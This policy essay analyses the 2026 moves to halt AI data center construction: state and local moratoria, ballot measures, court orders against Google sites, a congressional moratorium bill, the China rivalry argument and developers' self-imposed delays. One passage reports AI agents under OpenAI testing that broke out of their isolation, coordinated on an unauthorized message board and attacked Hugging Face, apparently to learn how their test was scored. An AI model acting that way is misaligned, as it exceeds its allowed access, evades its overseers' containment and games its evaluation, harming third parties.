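Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026. Maine came closest to enacting the first one. Its bill, which would have blocked new data centers above 20 megawatts until late 2027, reached the governor but did not become law. Data Center Watch says it fell one House vote short. A proposal in Oklahoma also failed.

One New York bill would have stopped permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until state agencies wrote new rules, according to Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). By June the legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause by executive order, making New York the first state with a moratorium.

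Hochul's order is narrower than the 20-megawatt bill. It pauses state environmental permits for one year for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Developers can still get permits if the state had already accepted their applications as complete (SiliconANGLE, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were waiting for a grid connection in New York in May, but the order will mostly affect projects whose owners have not yet spent much.

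Counties and towns have acted more often than states, and more than 100 had adopted moratoria by spring 2026. The moratoria differ greatly in length, as shown by these examples from *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18 months |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six months |
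| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Through 2031 |

Harpersville and Independence County had received no data center proposals. Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighboring town across the state line in Minnesota. A local government can easily stop projects that nobody has started, because no workers lose their jobs, no owner can demand compensation for a half-finished building, and the town gives up only future tax revenue.

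A project's survival can depend on whether a moratorium covers existing applications. Oldham County, Kentucky, removed its moratorium's exemption for them. A developer that had applied to build a 100-megawatt data center then gave up on building in the county.

Some places that already depend on data centers have become less welcoming to them, even though they have more to lose from restrictions. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The same month, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, limited state assistance and fast permitting for data centers (Obando, 2026, *Virginia's new data center rules raise questions for construction*). Neither decision closes existing data centers.

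States can also make construction less attractive by ending tax breaks. Of the 38 states that offered them in spring 2026, 28 were considering bills to reduce or end them. Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment in 2027, eight years early. Owners replace their servers every few years, so losing such an exemption would raise costs at existing sites as well as new ones.

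### The November 2026 ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections. They supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). The results were much more one-sided than Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but no single measure was as consequential.

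Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures that were moving forward in September, on subjects including zoning, noise, energy and water use, and whether new projects should require voter approval. Many of the measures would not ban data centers, so a resident could vote for a noise limit and still want the tax revenue from a new project.

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first American city to pass a referendum aimed at data centers. The measure requires voter approval only for a type of local tax financing for future projects worth more than $10 million, so a developer that does not need the financing can still build.

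### Court orders and the two Google sites

Courts usually stop a project because officials approved it improperly. In Pine Island, Minnesota, an environmental group challenged the city's environmental review of a planned $1 billion Google data center. Judge Patrick Biren blocked construction in May 2026, about two months before it was due to start, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. Biren noted in his order that the group's challenge would become moot once building began. The developer estimated that the delay could cost it $5 million or more, about 0.5% of the project's value.

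In November 2026, authorities halted two Google sites that were already under construction, as Lutz (2026) describes in *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*.

The Belgian site is in Farciennes, near Charleroi in the region of Wallonia. Google received a permit in 2024 for three air-cooled data centers. It later obtained an amended permit to combine two of them into one larger building cooled with water from the River Sambre. In August 2026 the region's planning minister, François Desquesnes, overturned the amended permit because of the project's water use and the risk of drought.

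Google appealed but kept building. Greenpeace Belgium then filed an urgent complaint with satellite images showing the work continuing. On November 26, inspectors went to the site and ordered about 300 construction workers to stop. A spokesperson for the regional government called the continued building a "major offence". Google said it had paused the work while it waited for further guidance.

Google argues that its original permit is still valid, and a court will hear the case in the new year. If the court agrees, Google may be able to return to the air-cooled design, though it might have to change or demolish work that fits only the larger building. Otherwise, Google would need a new permit for a partly built site. The company has committed €5 billion to data centers and AI in Belgium, but that figure covers more than Farciennes, so it does not measure the money at risk there.

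Wallonia stopped the work while the European Union was trying to speed up such projects. A law proposed in June 2026 would require each member country to create zones where officials decide on data center permits within 12 months. A November draft dropped a requirement to assess the effects on rivers and other water bodies in those zones, on the grounds that national permits already cover them. The permit system did catch the problem at Farciennes, but it took a campaign group's satellite images to get the decision enforced.

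The American site is in Botetourt County, in western Virginia. In June 2025 the county's supervisors added an agreement with Google to their agenda in the middle of a meeting and approved it 5 to 0 without discussion. A resident sued, and on November 23, 2026, Judge Michael Doucette ruled that the supervisors had violated Virginia's open-government law. He voided the county's actions on the project since that vote, ordered construction to stop and required a new public hearing.

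The Botetourt ruling concerned how the county made its decision, not whether a data center should be there. The supervisors could hold the hearing and approve the agreement again, which would delay Google by some months. But they would have to vote in front of residents who now know much more about the project, and after an election in which voters supported nearly every restriction on the ballot. The construction already done gives the supervisors an argument for approval that they did not have in 2025.

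At Farciennes the objection is to the water use itself, so a second attempt to get the same design approved would be harder. But the air-cooled buildings are a possible alternative for Google. LILCO had no comparable alternative to offer Suffolk County at Shoreham.

### Withdrawals by companies, and a project that went ahead

Companies sometimes cancel projects themselves, and it can be hard to tell how much opposition contributed. In early 2026, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina. The company cited zoning changes that had delayed the project, but residents had also protested and petitioned against it. Data Center Watch's count depends on judgments about cases like this.

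Other withdrawals are business decisions. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Hits Pause, CoreWeave Retreats* reports that Microsoft suddenly cancelled leases at several sites and abandoned some projects in early 2025, which led people to wonder whether the AI boom was ending. Microsoft now expects to spend $170 billion in 2026. A company that builds at many sites can drop some without reducing its total spending, so the number of cancelled projects is a poor measure of whether the buildout is slowing.

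Developers have also begun to challenge local refusals in court, with some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a very large data center. The developer sued, and the township settled. Lichtenberg reports that construction of the $16 billion project began only weeks after the community voted against it.

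## Whether the conditions for reversal could arise for AI

A government that wanted to change course on AI could try to stop the construction of new data centers, the use of existing ones, or the training of more capable models. Stopping one would leave the other two largely free to continue. Most local opponents of data centers want to stop construction, while people who fear an AI catastrophe are mainly worried about training.

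### Construction, use and training

In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could restrain the training of AI models much more easily than inference, which is the running of finished models for users. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could watch a limited number of huge training sites but hardly every small cluster of chips in the world.

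A halt to construction would not stop training. Developers could still train models on the chips they have, including those now serving customers. They would also learn to do more with the same chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a fixed stock of chips could do after three years what would take 27 times as many today. Progress might slow without new chips for experiments, but it would not end.

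A limit on training would leave most data centers in business. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Governments would gather all but the smallest clusters of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building data centers to serve them.

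| Target | Who could stop it now | What people would have instead |
|---|---|---|
| New construction | Counties, states, courts, Congress | Existing data centers, sites elsewhere |
| Use of existing data centers | Mainly Congress, with a new law | Much less AI |
| Training of more capable models | Developers, or Congress with a new law | Today's models |

Governments could reverse course on AI by banning new data centers, closing existing ones, or ending work on the most advanced models, and nuclear policy offers a rough precedent for each. Switzerland banned new reactors in 2017 but let the old ones run, Germany closed working reactors, and Congress ended the Clinch River breeder reactor project but left ordinary reactors alone. Closing existing data centers is the least likely of the three, because every cancelled program had some substitute and these data centers have no obvious one.

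### What the moratorium bill would stop

The broadest proposal in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced in the Senate in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

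Under the Senate bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would also have to stop, which most local moratoria do not require. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. It offers owners no compensation, so they would probably sue, as Germany's power companies did.

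The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks and other equipment as part of a data center. If replacing old chips with better ones counts as upgrading, existing sites would slowly fall behind. If it does not, owners could keep adding computing power in their existing buildings. Since owners may replace their servers about every six years, the definition could eventually matter as much as the ban on new buildings.

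*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity, although no clause stops anyone from using an existing data center or training a model in one. The conditions for lifting the moratorium connect it to AI safety. Congress would first have to require federal approval of AI products before their release. It would also have to share AI's economic gains with workers, protect electricity customers and the environment, let affected communities reject data centers, end subsidies and require union jobs.

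Congress would find that list very hard to pass, and the moratorium would last until it did. Sweden's nuclear phase-out depended on later politicians keeping a promise, and they didn't. Under the Sanders bill, construction would stay stopped if later politicians did nothing.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so at first the ban would cover nearly every foreign buyer. The ban would make it harder for American companies to build abroad instead, although its reach would depend on how well the United States could control chips made in other countries.

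### The votes in Congress

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). In June it gained the support of Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. But the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

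Democrats then won both chambers in November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that two weeks later several current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage. One was Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what legislation reaches the House floor. Well-placed committee members protected the supersonic transport and the Super Collider for years, but in the new Congress some of the best-placed members will want to stop construction. They will have to reintroduce the bill, because it expires with the current Congress in January.

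Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified the declared winners by their public positions.

| Winners | Number | Support a ban or moratorium | Support regulation or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 393 | 61 (16%) | 246 |
| Governors | 34 | 12 (35%) | 20 |

Only three of the winning congressional candidates supported development without also favoring some restriction. Sixty-one supported a ban or moratorium, but 57 of them were elected to the House, where passing a bill takes 218 votes if every member is present. Some of the 61 favor only state or local moratoria, so support for a national one may be lower. The count leaves out some races that were still undecided and senators who were not up for election.

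Support could grow quickly, as Senate opposition to the supersonic transport did between 1967 and 1970, but the parties are further apart on data centers than they were on the aircraft. Among the winners in Congress, 23% of Democrats but only 3% of Republicans supported a ban or moratorium.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the best-known Republican exception, called for a national moratorium the week after the election. He was the first Republican senator to do so, according to a Washington Examiner report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names Roger Marshall of Kansas as a possible Republican ally, but Marshall had promised support only for local moratoria.

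Hawley and Sanders are an unlikely pair, rather like the environmentalists and conservatives who ended Clinch River. But a moratorium, unlike a vote against funding, needs terms for ending it, and the two senators differ on those terms. Hawley wants the pause to last until Congress guarantees that data centers will not raise electricity rates, while Sanders wants it to last until Congress regulates AI itself.

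A national moratorium on new AI data centers would probably need more than a simple majority in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Trump administration supports the buildout, and Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026) describes the administration's efforts to speed up federal permits. A moratorium is therefore very unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

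Governors can act sooner. Data Center Watch lists Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico among the states whose incoming governors have called for pauses or conditional restrictions. Greg Abbott's order in August showed how much construction a Texas governor can delay, and his elected successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on restricting data centers. If several large states stopped issuing permits, companies could still build elsewhere in the country, but they would have fewer sites with enough electricity.

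### If data centers paid for their own power

Much of the opposition to data centers could disappear without any change to AI. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and secret deals with officials, and companies can fix most of these problems if they spend enough. They can build their own power stations, use less water for cooling and pay for new transmission lines.

Congress is closer to agreement on electricity costs than on a moratorium. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Trump had said he would sign it, but in September a Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough and proposed an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). The dispute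 was over how strongly to protect customers, and the parties could settle it with a compromise.

A compromise of this kind would satisfy Hawley's stated condition for ending a moratorium. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that developers should pay the added costs of power, and that a national moratorium would be a blunt and expensive way to make them. If the purpose is to protect customers, Hasan is probably right. A company that can spend tens of billions of dollars on a site can also afford a power station, and may prefer paying for one to years of delay.

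Cheaper electricity would not make a dangerous model safer. A data center with its own power station, recycled water and the town council's support can train the same models as one that residents oppose. People who want to slow AI because of catastrophic risk can gain allies from the dispute over electricity bills, but those allies may leave once their bills stop rising.

Opponents of the supersonic transport were in a better position than opponents of data centers, because engineers could not make the aircraft much quieter without making it heavier. Companies can often remove the local harm from a data center without giving up anything they need for training.

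### What protects the buildout

The strongest argument that the AI buildout will continue is that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not depend on yearly appropriations from Congress to pay for it. To stop them nationally, opponents would have to pass a new law instead of just refusing to fund a program.

Having many separate sites also protects the buildout, because no single local refusal can end it, and contractors, landowners and local governments in many states could lose money if it were cancelled. But every site brings new neighbors who may object, and the Clinch River reactor was cancelled even though its contracts were widely spread.

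Customers probably protect a program from cancellation better than contractors do. Data centers already earn revenue, while the cancelled American programs mostly promised benefits years away. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as businesses, armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, and as investors bet on further progress. Sweden's reactors similarly became harder to close once households had installed electric heating.

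However, this dependence is mainly on existing models. A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions would suffer if its data center closed, but not if a more capable model arrived two years late. Investors have more to lose from such a delay, because many are paying for data centers that they expect to produce better models.

Private investors can also stop funding AI without a vote. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters found that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction.

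The fall matters because the largest builders now spend more than their operations bring in, and many smaller ones depend on borrowed money. If investors demand higher returns to cover the risk of a moratorium, some projects will no longer be worth building even if no moratorium passes. Political delay at Shoreham was expensive for LILCO because the company was paying interest on an unfinished plant.

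A collapse in AI investment would not be a political reversal. It would be closer to the cancellation of the V.C. Summer nuclear project, whose owners no longer had reason to keep paying for it, and data center construction could resume when money became available again. A collapse could also win the AI industry some sympathy, as the aerospace industry's troubles did in 1971, and a president who favors data centers might respond with loans or tax breaks.

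### The argument from rivalry with China

Supporters of AI development also argue that it would be too risky for the United States to stop while China continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also thinks AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely.

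American politicians also cited foreign competition to defend the supersonic transport and the Super Collider, and Congress cancelled both anyway. But a country could do without its own supersonic airliner, whereas it might feel much less safe if a rival had far better AI for cyberattacks or weapons research.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States stopped training for two years and China did not, the lead would probably be gone. Halting only construction would shrink the lead more slowly. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a good argument against a long, one-sided halt to training, but a weaker one against a short pause or one that both countries observe.

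The heads of two leading AI developers have accepted the second possibility. According to the Sanders bill's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026 by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which lets officials warn each other but does not limit what either country builds.

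A real agreement would need inspections. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. China would also have to find the terms fair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China could easily object on those grounds to Amodei's plan, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports to it.

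Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reverse the order, with the United States first pausing AI research, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States cannot solve the problem by slowing down unilaterally. The plan depends on officials recognizing early that talks have failed, which could be difficult if China kept negotiating while it caught up.

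A treaty limiting AI could also make restraint last longer, because leaving it might be as awkward for a country as leaving the Concorde program would have been for Britain.

### Could an accident do what Fukushima did?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

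The political response was limited. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and asked at a Senate hearing "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", according to Newsweek. California sued the company on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the break-in had not changed what Hawley wanted from data centers. When he called for a moratorium that month, his condition for ending it was a guarantee on electricity rates.

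Fukushima had a much greater effect in Germany than the Hugging Face attack has had on AI, for reasons that mostly do not yet apply to AI. Fukushima frightened voters who lived near reactors, while the Hugging Face attack had few effects that the public could see. Germany also had a recent law phasing out nuclear power that it could return to. Congress has a moratorium bill it could take up after a worse accident, but the bill has never become law, and companies have not planned for it.

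After a nuclear accident, the reactor is the obvious thing to close, and shutting it down removes most of the risk. An AI accident would come from a model, which its developer could run in another data center or a thief could copy. Politicians would have more reason to restrict the model or its developer than to stop work on a data center being built in another state. An accident is therefore more likely to lead to rules on testing and training than to a halt in construction.

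The emergency-planning rule adopted after the Three Mile Island accident later helped Suffolk County delay the Shoreham nuclear plant. Similarly, if a modest AI accident led Congress to require permits for large training runs, the agency issuing them could stop those runs after a worse accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most fail.

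Waiting for a disaster would still be a dangerous plan. Germany could close its reactors after Fukushima because all of them were under control. Barnett argues that if someone had released or stolen a dangerous model, governments could not be sure they had deleted every copy. By the time governments had the political support to act, it might be too late for action to work.

### Developers that slow themselves down

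Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and on November 30 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend, and its security against theft.

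Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The delay could still be expensive for Anthropic if a competitor releases a better product first.

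Another of Amodei's proposals may do more. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The aim is to slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic will try a waiting period of 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
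|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that developers keep the rule in place as progress speeds up. The estimate for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Two months would give safety researchers some useful time, but it would not be a reversal.

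OpenAI made a proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

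An agreed limit needs a shared way to measure AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, as described by Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so developers could agree not to go below a certain value on a shared set of texts. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A developer could stop at the agreed perplexity and then make the model much better at difficult tasks through further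 training.

Officials relaxed Kennedy's limits on the supersonic transport program when Boeing could not meet them. OpenAI's limits would also change over time, as people became more confident in the safeguards. If the developers decide when to relax the limits, they will be under the same pressure as those officials, with much more money at stake.

Amodei's proposals for legislation go further, because they would give the government a veto over any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A government that shared Amodei's confidence might rarely use its veto.

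### What earlier writers concluded about restraint

Some writers on AI had already looked to history for examples of technological restraint. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, describes many of them. Countries considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, most of which ended without a weapon. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union dropped plans for an early computer network. Maas later reported collecting about 160 possible cases, many of which still needed analysis.

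Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that countries didn't build. When they do hear of an abandoned technology, they often assume it would never have worked.

Some technologies are abandoned because they do not work well enough. Maas attributed the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to the idea that gasoline cars were more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that poor batteries were a more likely explanation, since the energy batteries could store for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. This is a good objection, because if engineers abandoned a technology that worked poorly, the case is weak evidence of whether governments can stop one that works well. The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are better evidence, because other countries had shown that such weapons worked.

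Maas found that restraint had been more likely when a technology had a long and uncertain path to success with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled its development, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these features absent or weaker in AI, so he did not expect restraint to be easy. Since then AI has become much more profitable, and several companies compete to develop it, but public dislike, at least of data centers, has grown. His more recent work is about how international rules can adapt as AI changes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his 2025 book on the subject, notes that governments still have great power to regulate, while AI companies control much of the expertise and infrastructure that regulation depends on.

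Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that slowing a valuable technology is ordinary. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace argued that economic value had not made these technologies unstoppable, though she did not claim that all this caution was wise. She also argued that a delay can be worthwhile even if it is temporary.

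Most of Grace's examples are technologies that people held back before large industries depended on them. These examples are therefore better evidence that governments could delay the next generation of AI than that governments could shut down today's data centers. Nuclear power is the main exception, but even there, countries found it easier to stop building reactors than to close working ones.

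One objection Grace lists is that slowing AI now could make later progress faster and more abrupt. If governments limited training but companies kept building data centers, developers would have far more computing power when the limit ended, and could use it all at once. Limiting construction as well would reduce this risk, so people worried about catastrophe have some reason to care about data centers.
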